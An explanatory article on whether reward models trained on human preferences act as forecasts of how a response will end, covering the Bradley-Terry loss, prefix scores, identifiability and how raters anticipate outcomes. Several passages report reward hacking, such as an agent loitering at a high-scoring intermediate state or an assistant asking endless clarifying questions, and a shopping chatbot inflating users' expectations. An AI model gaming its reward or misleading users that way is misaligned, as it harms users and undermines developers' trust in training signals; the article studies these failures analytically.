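# What Preference-Trained Reward Models Learn About How a Text Will End

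## What is the difference between scoring a text and predicting how it will end?

A reward model is a language model that outputs a numerical score for a piece of text. To train it, developers have a person read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, then adjust the model until the picked response tends to get the higher score. The scores can then be used in place of human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, one model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to produce responses that score well.

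A reward model learns from people's comparisons of finished responses, but it will also output a score for half a response. That score, or something else in the network, might predict how good the response will be once it is complete. Grading a finished text does not obviously require such a prediction.

### How developers build a reward model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and a last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers take out this last layer and put in one with a single output. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as an inner product:

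r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state at the end of the response, and u is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The formula multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. Geometrically, u is a direction, called the reward direction, and the score measures how far h extends along it.

Every finished response ends with an end-of-text token, and developers normally read the reward model's score at that token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. They fine-tuned a language model on human-written summaries, gave it a new output layer with random weights, and trained it on one pass through 92,858 comparisons. They appended an end-of-text token to every summary and took the score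 from that token alone. Their largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, agreed with the human choice on about 69% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The training loss comes from a model of pairwise choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it as follows. Suppose each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Now write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative. The probability becomes

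P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Say one response scores 3 and another scores −1. The gap is 4, and σ(4) is 0.982, so the predicted odds that a person prefers the first response are about 55 to 1. If the person did prefer it, the loss is 0.018 and training barely changes the model. If the person chose the other one, the loss is 4.018 and training makes a much larger update to narrow the gap. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693 whichever response the person prefers.

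The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 103 and 99 give the same loss as 3 and −1. A single score therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Huang and colleagues did this by shifting all the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The loss also uses only the outputs at the two end-of-text tokens, not those at any earlier token.

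### What an unfinished text is worth

Language models write one token at a time, so every response passes through a long series of unfinished states. Call the text up to some token a prefix, the text that follows it until the response ends a continuation, and the language model that does the writing the policy. The value function is the average final reward over the continuations that the policy would write:

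V(prefix) = E[final reward | prefix]

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines V token by token. The reward is zero for every token except the end-of-text token, where it is the reward model's score for the whole response. V at the end-of-text token is therefore that score. At any earlier token, V is the average of its possible values one token later, weighted by the policy's probability of generating each next token.

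A small tree makes this concrete. After a certain prefix the policy writes one of two endings, with equal probability. One ending earns a reward of 3 and the other earns −1. So

V = ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1

Neither finished response scores 1. That number is a prediction that averages over the two possible endings, so someone could score both endings perfectly and never have reason to produce it.

The value of 1 also depends on which policy finishes the text, so we can't say how good a response "will be" without specifying the policy. With the same prefix, a better policy that reaches the good ending nine times in ten raises V to 2.6, and a weaker one that reaches it a quarter of the time lowers V to 0. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) give a formal version of this point in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, where the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an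 unsafe one. They stop the policy from writing any token whose value falls below a threshold, and prove that the expected reward from every prefix the new policy can reach is at least as high as before. In the tree, a threshold of 0 would cut off the bad ending and raise V from 1 to 3.

For a reward model, the policy is hard to identify. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, takes it to be whatever produced the training responses, and notes that the target changes once reinforcement learning starts to change the policy. The training responses rarely come from one source. In the Reddit data that Huang and colleagues used, the training comparisons cover 47 pairings of policies. If such a reward model forecasts anything, it presumably forecasts what a mixture of those policies would write next.

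The tree can also be summarized in ways other than an average. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion, which here gives 3. A soft value, which weights good continuations more heavily than the plain average, falls between 1 and 3. The right choice depends on the use. A forecast usually means the plain average under the policy that will continue the text. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives this average as the best possible score for a search procedure that commits to one prefix and then returns one completion drawn from it.

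V also differs from the quality of the text so far, as Nikulkov points out. A clumsy opening can have a high value if the policy reliably recovers from it, while V can be low after a flawless opening if the policy usually fails at a hard part still to come. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can grade partial work without forecasting how it will end. They traditionally learn from labels that mark whether a step is correct, and Lambert notes that these labels do not necessarily indicate whether the solution is on the right path.

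### Two ways to read a score in mid-response

Most reward models inherit causal attention from the language models they start from, so each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Apart from rounding, the output at token 100 of a 200-token response is the same as the last output when the model is run on the first 100 tokens alone. One pass over a finished response therefore yields a score for every prefix of it. Nikulkov observes that this suits the architecture to forecasting, since the information available to the network at token 100 is exactly what V at token 100 conditions on.

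The alternative is to cut the text at token 100 and add an end-of-text token. This makes the input a short, finished response, so the researcher is now asking how good the text is if it stops there.

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" and the prefix "The answer is". As a finished response this is useless, and a sensible reward model should score it very low. As a prefix it is promising, because nearly any competent policy will write "Rome" next. Put some made-up numbers on it. Stopping here earns −4, the responses that go on earn 2 on average, and the policy stops at this point once in a thousand times. Then

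V = 0.001 × (−4) + 0.999 × 2 = 1.994

V averages the scores of all the ways the text could end, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each one. The stop-here score covers only the ending where the text stops now. After "The answer is", the policy is very unlikely to stop, so the stop-here score and V should be far apart. After "The answer is Rome.", the policy will probably stop, so the two should nearly agree.

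The value can also be lower than the score. Nikulkov's test cases include the answer "Rome" and two responses that begin with it and then go wrong: "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia, and "Rome, also known as The City of Love". If a policy tends to add such endings, the value at "Rome" is lower than the score for stopping there.

The account so far describes what each reading should measure, but getting a number is no evidence that the reading measures it. Lambert's sample code and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, both take the output at the last real token, whatever that token is, so a cut-off response triggers no error message. The reading with the end-of-text token at least uses the position that the loss trained, though on broken-off sentences of a kind that people seldom compare. The reading without it uses positions that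 the loss never trained, and practitioners have learned to be wary of this second reading. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert warns that responses cut off by a length limit lead to "unpredictable scores", and advises developers to score only at the end-of-text token and to give over-long responses a penalty instead. Both readings are called prefix scores, so a result about prefix scores is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

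### Three tests of a forecast

Economists have long tested whether published numbers are good forecasts, and their tests also apply to reward model scores. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, start from a standard theorem that if the penalty is the square of the forecast's error, the best forecast is the average outcome given the available information. V is that average when the outcome is the final reward and the information is the prefix. Nikulkov checks three consequences of the theorem on reward models, comparing the score at each prefix with the same model's score for the finished response. Below, the error is the final score minus the prefix score.

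A true forecast has no average bias, meaning that its errors average zero over many responses. In the tree, a prefix score of 1 gives an error of +2 half the time and −2 the other half. A prefix score of 2 would give errors of +1 and −3, which average −1, so it is too high. But a forecaster can pass this test by accident. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) points out that forecasts can be too high under some conditions and too low under others, so that the errors cancel.

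The grouping of responses also matters, because only the average over all of them tests the forecast. Nikulkov plots the bias separately for responses that won their comparison and those that lost, and even a perfect forecast looks biased under that split. In the tree, the correct forecast of 1 is 2 points too low for every response that turns out well and 2 points too high for every response that turns out badly, because nobody could tell from the prefix which it would be.

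The errors should also be uncorrelated with the forecast. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), which applies this test to price predictions by language models, explains that forecasters know their own forecast, so if it helps to predict the error, they should have used it to reduce the error. Suppose two equally common prefixes have true values of 1 and −1. A model that outputs 2 and −2 has no average bias, but its high scores are too high and its low scores too low, so score and error are negatively correlated. If it outputs 0.5 and −0.5 instead, its scores are too close to zero and the correlation is positive. The full condition is much stricter, since the errors of a true forecast are uncorrelated with anything one can compute from the prefix, including its length. If long prefixes reliably get final scores lower than their prefix scores, the model overvalues length.

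Finally, the error should shrink as the prefix grows. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, explain why with basketball, where a five-point lead early in a game reveals much less about who will win than the same lead near the end. Patton and Timmermann show that the mean squared error of an optimal forecast never rises as the outcome gets closer, and falls whenever relevant information arrives. In the tree, the squared error is 4 at the prefix and 0 once the text shows which ending is under way. In general, the error need not reach zero just before the end-of-text token, because the policy could still add something that makes the text better or worse. A jump in the score at the end is therefore compatible with honest forecasting.

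The three tests work best together. A model that outputs the overall average for every prefix has no bias, and its errors are uncorrelated with its forecast, which never changes. It fails only because its error doesn't shrink as it reads more text. Smoothness is a poor substitute for any of the three tests, since a prefix score that changes gradually from token to token may be predicting nothing. Patton and Timmermann warn that checks that don't use the outcome can show only that a series of forecasts is consistent with itself, which can be true even of a series unrelated to the outcome.

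All three tests treat the reward model's own final score as correct. A model could therefore pass all of them by accurately predicting its final scores, even if those scores don't match what people like.

### Three claims to keep apart

The statement that reward models "learn to predict the ending" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a reward model predicts how a text will end can mean that its score is itself a forecast. In that case, the score partway through a response, without an end-of-text token, is close to V for some policy one can name. The three tests are directly relevant to this claim.

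A reward model's hidden state can contain a forecast of how the text will end that does not show in the score. The score depends only on the part of the hidden state that lies along the reward direction. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, with the score depending only on the first. If the second equaled V, the hidden state would contain a perfect forecast, but the prefix score would not reflect it. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small predictor that they train on the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, not that the reward model uses it.

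Saying that a reward model can predict how a text will end can also mean that developers can teach it to do so with a little further training. The architecture allows this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, uses the same design for reward models and value functions, a language model whose last layer is replaced by a single output. They differ in their training target. The critic, the network that estimates V during reinforcement learning, is trained to predict the reward still to come. If a reward model learns to forecast quickly under such training, it may have partly computed the forecast already, or the underlying language model may be good at learning almost anything from text. We can't tell which explanation is right from the success alone.

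## Does training on finished responses force a reward model to predict endings?

Training on finished responses does not force a reward model to predict endings. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the model's outputs for two finished responses, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss whatever it outputs for unfinished ones. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this. Reward models could still learn to predict endings, because many solutions fit the data equally well and the way developers train these models favors some solutions over others.

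### The theorem and its proof

Rashid and colleagues studied methods that use a reward model to steer a language model token by token. These methods make sense only if the reward model's scores for unfinished text are informative. They prove (Theorem 1) that a reward model trained to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign any score to a partial one.

The proof splits the score of a text into contributions from its tokens. Take a response of three tokens. Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the scores after one, two and three tokens, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ for the rewards of the individual tokens. Then

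s₁ = t₁
s₂ = t₁ + t₂
s₃ = t₁ + t₂ + t₃

These three equations have six unknowns, and training on full responses fixes only s₃. If s₃ is 3, we can pick any values for s₁ and s₂, and token rewards of s₁, s₂ − s₁ and 3 − s₂ will satisfy all three equations. For example, prefix scores of 1 and 2 give token rewards of 1, 1 and 1. Prefix scores of −40 and 500 give −40, 540 and −497, which also add up to 3. Likewise, in a response of n tokens, training on full responses doesn't determine the scores of the n − 1 unfinished prefixes.

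The loss depends only on the scores of finished responses, so changing a prefix's score doesn't affect it. In the tree from the previous section, a prefix has two equally likely endings that score 3 and −1. If one reward model outputs 1 at the prefix and another outputs −40, but both score the endings correctly, they have the same loss whichever ending a person prefers. More comparisons of finished responses won't distinguish between them, even though the first model's output equals V and the second's is far below it.

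Rashid and colleagues also give an extreme case, in which every token before the last has a reward of zero and the last token's reward is the whole score. The prefix score is then zero until the response ends, so a method that uses this model to steer generation would get no guidance until the final token. Nearly all of the text would be what the language model would have written anyway.

Mudgal and colleagues used this same arrangement of rewards to define V, yet V is usually nonzero at earlier tokens. The prefix score in the extreme case differs from V because it adds up the reward earned so far, while V is the average reward still to come. At the prefix in the tree, the prefix score is 0 and V is 1. A model like this could be an excellent grader without outputting a forecast.

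Under the theorem, V is still determined by the final scores and the policy, so anyone who has both can estimate it by sampling continuations and averaging their scores. But the Bradley-Terry loss does not include that calculation or require the model to learn how likely each ending is.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, had already proved more broadly that even unlimited comparisons of complete runs don't fully determine the reward at each step. One can assign an arbitrary number Φ to every intermediate state, then add to each step's reward the Φ of the state it reaches minus the Φ of the state it leaves. (They also discount later rewards, which doesn't matter here.) Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for Φ at the start and at the end. Φ has to be zero at the end and the same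 at every start, so all totals shift equally and every comparison stays the same. If the states are prefixes, Φ is the arbitrary amount that one can add to a prefix score.

They also prove that comparing fragments of runs removes this freedom if people judge a fragment only by the reward earned within it. Rashid and colleagues address the problem by training the reward model on prefixes.

### A separate zero point for every prompt

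The loss leaves the overall level of the scores open too. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), if people compared every possible pair of runs, their choice probabilities would fix the total rewards up to one constant. Reward model data contain no comparisons between prompts, so here each prompt has a constant of its own. For any function C of the prompt,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

gives exactly the same loss as r. If the responses to one prompt score 3 and −1 and the responses to another score 103 and 99, it doesn't follow that the second pair is any better.

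Before the policy has written any tokens, V is the average reward for the prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that this average is "not identified" under the Bradley-Terry model, meaning that even unlimited comparisons would not determine it.

Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x is harmless for reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that the optimal policy stays the same. The constant does matter when someone compares absolute scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives the example of taking the minimum of several reward models' scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). To correct this, the paper adds a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair's sum toward zero. Scores of 103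 and 99 would incur a much larger penalty than 3 and −1.

Adding 5 to the score of every finished response, but not to the scores of prefixes, leaves the loss unchanged and makes every prefix score 5 points too low. The model would then fail the bias test, but it might still rank unfinished responses perfectly. Bias alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned nothing about endings.

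In practice, the levels are far from arbitrary. Hasanaliyev and colleagues took 4,000 prompts, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the reward model's scores. They then tried to predict that average from the prompt alone with a linear model on an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes to represent the text. For one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Within math prompts they explained only 19% to 34%, so part of the success comes from distinguishing types of prompt.

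They suggest two reasons, which they call speculation. Preference datasets usually have many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push the model toward a single scale. And some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt. But a level can be predictable without being meaningful. For example, C(x) would be very easy to predict if it were 100 for coding questions and 0 for everything else.

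Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, come closer to testing whether the levels mean anything. They pooled the responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and looked up people's ratings of their helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Then they repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score on twelve other responses to the same prompt. This cancels any C(x) and leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The selected responses were then less helpful for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairwise comparisons, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points, even though their training loss had not constrained the levels.

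The levels also reflect much besides quality. On a second dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores lay between prompts. Training directly on the levels also helps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. The larger model trained with this target selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by its counterpart without it.

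So for prompt levels, the loss allows anything and training finds something partly informative. The same could be true of prefix scores.

### What training finds among the solutions that the loss allows

Theorem 1 assumes that a reward model can give each text any score, independently of the scores it gives other texts. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, which start from a pretrained language model and change in small steps during training. Its prefix scores therefore depend on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Skalse and colleagues expect that when a reward learned in one environment is used in another with very different states, the result will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm". Scoring a prefix with a model trained on finished responses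 is arguably a case of this.

Razin and colleagues work out what one training step does to the score of a text outside the training data. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed and only the reward direction changes. After a step on one comparison,

change in score = η · g · ⟨h(text), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The score rises if the text's hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's.

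They apply the formula to complete responses, but it needs only a hidden state, so we can also apply it to a prefix. Say the hidden states are (2, 1) for the chosen response and (0, 1) for the rejected one, so the difference is (2, 0). A prefix with hidden state (1.5, 4) has an inner product of 3 with that difference, so its score goes up. A prefix with hidden state (−1, 4) has an inner product of −2, so its score goes down. Training changed both scores by definite amounts, even though neither prefix appeared in the loss.

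Razin and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with one-token responses that the model can rank perfectly, the reward direction converges to the one that separates chosen from rejected responses by the widest margin. If something similar holds for real reward models, the loss may allow a score of −40 at the prefix in the tree without training ever producing it. Developers usually train the whole network, which adds hard-to-interpret terms to the formula, but Razin and colleagues found that their main predictions held up in experiments that did this.

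The formula gives a prefix a definite score for resembling good finished responses, but it has no term for how the prefix will end, so the score is not a forecast. The score will still agree with a forecast if prefixes that look like good responses tend to become good responses. That seems plausible for a clear, polite explanation, but less so for a math solution whose hardest step is still to come.

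Rashid and colleagues ran one small check on a real reward model. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, leaving the last ten whole. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, and on 80% of the whole ones. This would be expected if prefix scores were noise, but with so few pairs at each length, the percentages could easily change in a repeat. The check also compares the scores with people's guesses about the endings, not with the quality of the finished summaries.

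### What could push prefix scores toward a forecast

The influences below are hypotheses, and only measurements can show how strong each of them is.

A reward model applies the same weights at every token. If it has learned to lower the score of a finished response for containing a factual error, the same computation may lower the score at the token where the error occurs. Shared weights would mostly produce scores that reflect the quality of the text so far. Those scores should correlate with V, because a response that is good up to the halfway point often stays good. If shared weights strongly influence the halfway scores, those scores should rank a pair of responses correctly more often than chance.

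Some finished responses are also the beginnings of longer ones. "Rome" can be a complete answer in one comparison and the first word of a longer answer in another. Training on the short answer then constrains the score of that prefix, at least if developers read the score at the last ordinary token. But the reward model learns the value of stopping there, which is close to V where the policy is likely to stop and can be far from V elsewhere. Prefix scores learned from short responses should therefore be most accurate at the ends of sentences and poor in the middle of them.

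Pretraining could enable a reward model to actually anticipate endings. A language model has learned to predict the next token, so its hidden state in mid-sentence encodes something about what is likely to follow. If the hidden state after "The capital of Italy is" resembles the hidden state after the correct answer, the reward direction may reflect that resemblance before the answer appears. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also attribute the predictability of prompt levels to the fact that the reward model is fine-tuned from a pretrained language model.

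### What could push them away from one

The loss trains the score at the last position only. In a transformer, later tokens draw on the lower-layer states of earlier tokens, but no token draws on another token's final-layer state. In the middle of a response, the final-layer state therefore affects only the score at that token, which the loss ignores. Any change to that state or score is a side effect of training the last position. Nikulkov concludes that standard training leaves the intermediate outputs as noise. If a network did compute a forecast because it helped with grading, the forecast would more likely sit in the lower layers, where a probe might find it but the prefix score would not show it.

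A network could also use the end-of-text token as a switch, keeping its evaluation of the response in parts of the hidden state that do not affect the score and moving it onto the reward direction only when that token arrives. Prefix scores would then be flat or meaningless, with a jump at the end, much like Rashid and colleagues' extreme case. This requires a token that appears only at the end. If developers instead read the score at the last ordinary token, a model with causal attention cannot detect that the response is over, so it can't switch the score on. Reward models scored this way should have more orderly prefix scores.

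Random starting weights could also add noise to the scores of unfinished responses. Developers often give the new output layer random weights, as Huang and colleagues did. In Razin and colleagues' formula, training changes the reward direction only along differences between chosen and rejected responses, so any part of the hidden state in which the two never differ keeps its random starting weight. If every training score comes from an end-of-text token, a feature such as "this sentence is unfinished" may hardly vary in training but vary a lot between prefixes. Developers could test for this noise by training two reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random output layers. If the noise matters, the two models should largely agree on finished responses and disagree on unfinished ones.

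## Do people's preference labels already contain expectations about what comes next?

People's labels probably do contain expectations, but mostly about what happens after a response ends. Someone comparing two responses may pick the one they expect to turn out better once a user replies, runs the code or follows the advice. The reward model then learns from that expectation along with the quality of the text. The value function V instead concerns the text that the policy has yet to write before the response ends. So even if labels reflect a lot of foresight about consequences, the reward model could still output noise halfway through a response.

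### Three models of how people choose

Researchers have mostly studied this foresight with short clips of an agent moving through a game, because a clip usually ends before the game does. In each state s_t of a clip, from s₀ to s_T, the agent takes action a_t and earns a reward r(s_t, a_t), which measures what the person ultimately wants. The three main models of how people choose between clips all use the Bradley-Terry form and differ only in how they score a clip.

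The usual score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during the clip:

partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t), for t = 0 to T − 1

This ignores everything after the last state. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)], for t = 0 to T − 1

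V*(s_t) is the total reward expected from state s_t onward if the agent acts optimally. Q*(s_t, a_t) is the total reward expected if the agent takes action a_t first and acts optimally afterwards. Lower regret is better, so the score is the negative of the regret.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, start from the partial return and add the person's own estimate of what is still to come:

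bootstrapped return = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T), for t = 0 to T − 1

Here V(s_T) is the reward that the person expects after the last state, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of -1 for each step. One clip shows the robot taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| Score | Toward the goal | Away from the goal | Chance of choosing "toward" |
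|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Minus regret | 0 | −4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 7 = −9 | 98% |

Regret and bootstrapped return agree here because the robot's moves involve no luck and the person's estimates are correct. They can differ when luck is involved. For example, a winning lottery ticket raises the bootstrapped return, but buying it still adds to the regret because it was a bad bet.

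The regret and bootstrapped-return models also differ when the person has mistaken beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot can leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other, right next to the goal, may prefer the clip in which it moves away from the goal. A learner that assumes regret, and correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, will wrongly infer a large reward at the edge. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to the person's V without changing its estimate of the reward. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who had the same goal but disagreed about whether the grid wraps around. Fitting r and V as separate functions recovered the same reward from both, though it took about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

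Real people also seem to look ahead. Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game, with the rewards stated in dollars, and collected 1,812 choices between clips from the 50 who showed that they understood it. The average loss was 0.62 when the researchers predicted the choices from partial return and 0.57 when they used regret, where guessing gives 0.69. The two models typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret therefore fits better, but neither fits well. A second, more direct analysis found that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the vehicle's position more.

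How much people look ahead depends on what researchers ask of them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge clips by either partial return or regret, and the participants' choices closely followed the model they had learned. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only for some models and settings. Two reward models trained on the same responses could therefore learn different amounts of foresight if their developers gave raters different instructions.

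### Why one score cannot separate reward from expectation

A chat response is like a one-step clip. The prompt is the first state, the response is the action, and the last state is the conversation with the response added. If the conversation ends there, the last state has no further value and all three models predict the same choices. Their predictions differ when the conversation continues.

Suppose a user asks who won the football final without saying which kind of football. One response guesses and names a winner, and the other asks which kind. Say the guess is worth 1, since it may be right, and the rater expects nothing after it. The clarifying question is worth 0 in itself, but the rater expects it to lead to an answer worth 3. Under partial return, the rater picks the question with probability σ(0 − 1), or 27%. Under bootstrapped return, the probability is σ(3 − 1), or 88%.

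A reward model trained on many choices of the second kind would learn to score the question 2 points above the guess. It would learn the same gap from raters who never look ahead and simply like the question 2 points more. Marklund and Van Roy can separate the reward r from the anticipated value V because their clips have several steps and V counts only at the last one. This doesn't work with single responses. Each response leads to its own state, so its reward and anticipated value always appear as one sum.

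Real raters may be less far-sighted than the one in the example. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters who see only one turn often prefer a complete answer that assumes one interpretation of the request over a clarifying question, because they find it hard to judge what the question will lead to.

### When training treats anticipated value as reward

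Assuming that people choose by partial return when they actually choose by regret can be harmless. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that a learner making this mistake learns the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest advantage behaves optimally without planning further ahead. RLHF usually works like this, since it optimizes each response on its own and ignores later turns. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why learning from preferences works so well even though partial return describes people's choices poorly.

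The trouble starts when an agent can collect the same anticipated value again and again. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this in an environment with three states:

- A common state earns 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- An intermediate state comes next and earns −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
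- The goal earns a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

Theorem 2 assumes that people compare single steps from the same starting state and choose by bootstrapped return, while the learner assumes they choose by partial return. Because the two steps share a starting state, the choice depends only on the values of the states they lead to. With unlimited data that connects all the states, the learned reward is then V* plus a constant.

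When M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy keeps moving. One round takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns a true reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.1 per step. The learned rewards, up to a constant, are 0 for the common state, 16.8 for the intermediate state and 18.9 for the goal. Under these rewards, a full round earns only (16.8 + 18.9) / 17 = 2.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate state earns 16.8. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst any policy can get.

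Marklund and colleagues also prove that mixing even a little of V* into the reward leads to this outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. They cite a real case from 2018 in which an agent trained on a learned reward played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to cross a ladder to get a key but stayed at the top rung indefinitely. They acknowledge that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be the exact mixture of r and V* that their definition requires.

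The advantage does not have this problem, because it subtracts the value of the agent's current state. In the example, staying at the intermediate state has an advantage of −2.1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting there. For a chat model, the amount subtracted is the value of the prompt, which is one of the constants C(x) that the loss does not determine. We therefore can't tell from preference labels whether a reward model has learned the safe score or the unsafe one.

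Whether preference labels contain expectations about what comes next makes no difference if training scores each response separately, but it could matter a great deal if developers trained a chat model to maximize the sum of its scores over a whole conversation. The model might then ask one clarifying question after another, each time being rewarded for a better answer that it never gives. Knox and colleagues found a similar problem in small grid worlds, where an agent trained on an imperfectly learned advantage would avoid finishing the task if some loop had a positive total score.

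### Foresight compared with hindsight

If labels contain forecasts, they should change when raters learn what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers who can't see the products' features. They trained one version on labels that a simulated rater gave right after the conversation, and another on labels the rater gave after also seeing how a simulated purchase turned out.

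They then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
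| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate is based on whether buyers keep or return the product.

The first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, which suggests that the early ratings partly reflected people's expectations about the product and that the chatbot had inflated those expectations. People may also have lowered their ratings because they found out that the chatbot had misled them. Even so, a reward model trained on immediate labels would learn people's forecasts, including the errors, and the policy could then raise its score by making those errors worse.

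Developers can also use a simulation to forecast what comes next. Zhang and colleagues gave a model ambiguous questions and had it propose clarifying ones. They simulated users who each had a different reading in mind, continued the conversation for another turn, and ranked the clarifying questions by how many users got the answer they wanted. They also ranked the same clarifying questions with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. They then trained three language models on each ranking and measured how well the final answers matched the expected ones, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missing answers.

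| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rankings | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Ranked by the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ranked by simulated outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The reward model's ranking helped one language model somewhat and made little difference to the other two. Any expectations in its training labels apparently gave little information about which clarifying question would lead to the right answer. The comparison with the simulation was uneven, though, because the simulation used the correct answers, which the reward model did not have.

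Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, provide a cleaner comparison. They score a response by the average reward of the whole conversation over simulated future turns:

score(response) = E[reward of the whole conversation | conversation so far, response]

This reward is a value function over turns instead of tokens. On a document-editing task, computing it with one to three simulated turns produced better documents than computing it with none, and users had less text to read. In a separate study with 201 people, the resulting assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, compared with models trained without the simulation. These gains show that immediate scores can leave out consequences that matter. But the immediate scores here came from automatic measures and a language model acting as judge, so the results don't measure how much human labels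 leave out.

### The consequences of a response and the rest of its text

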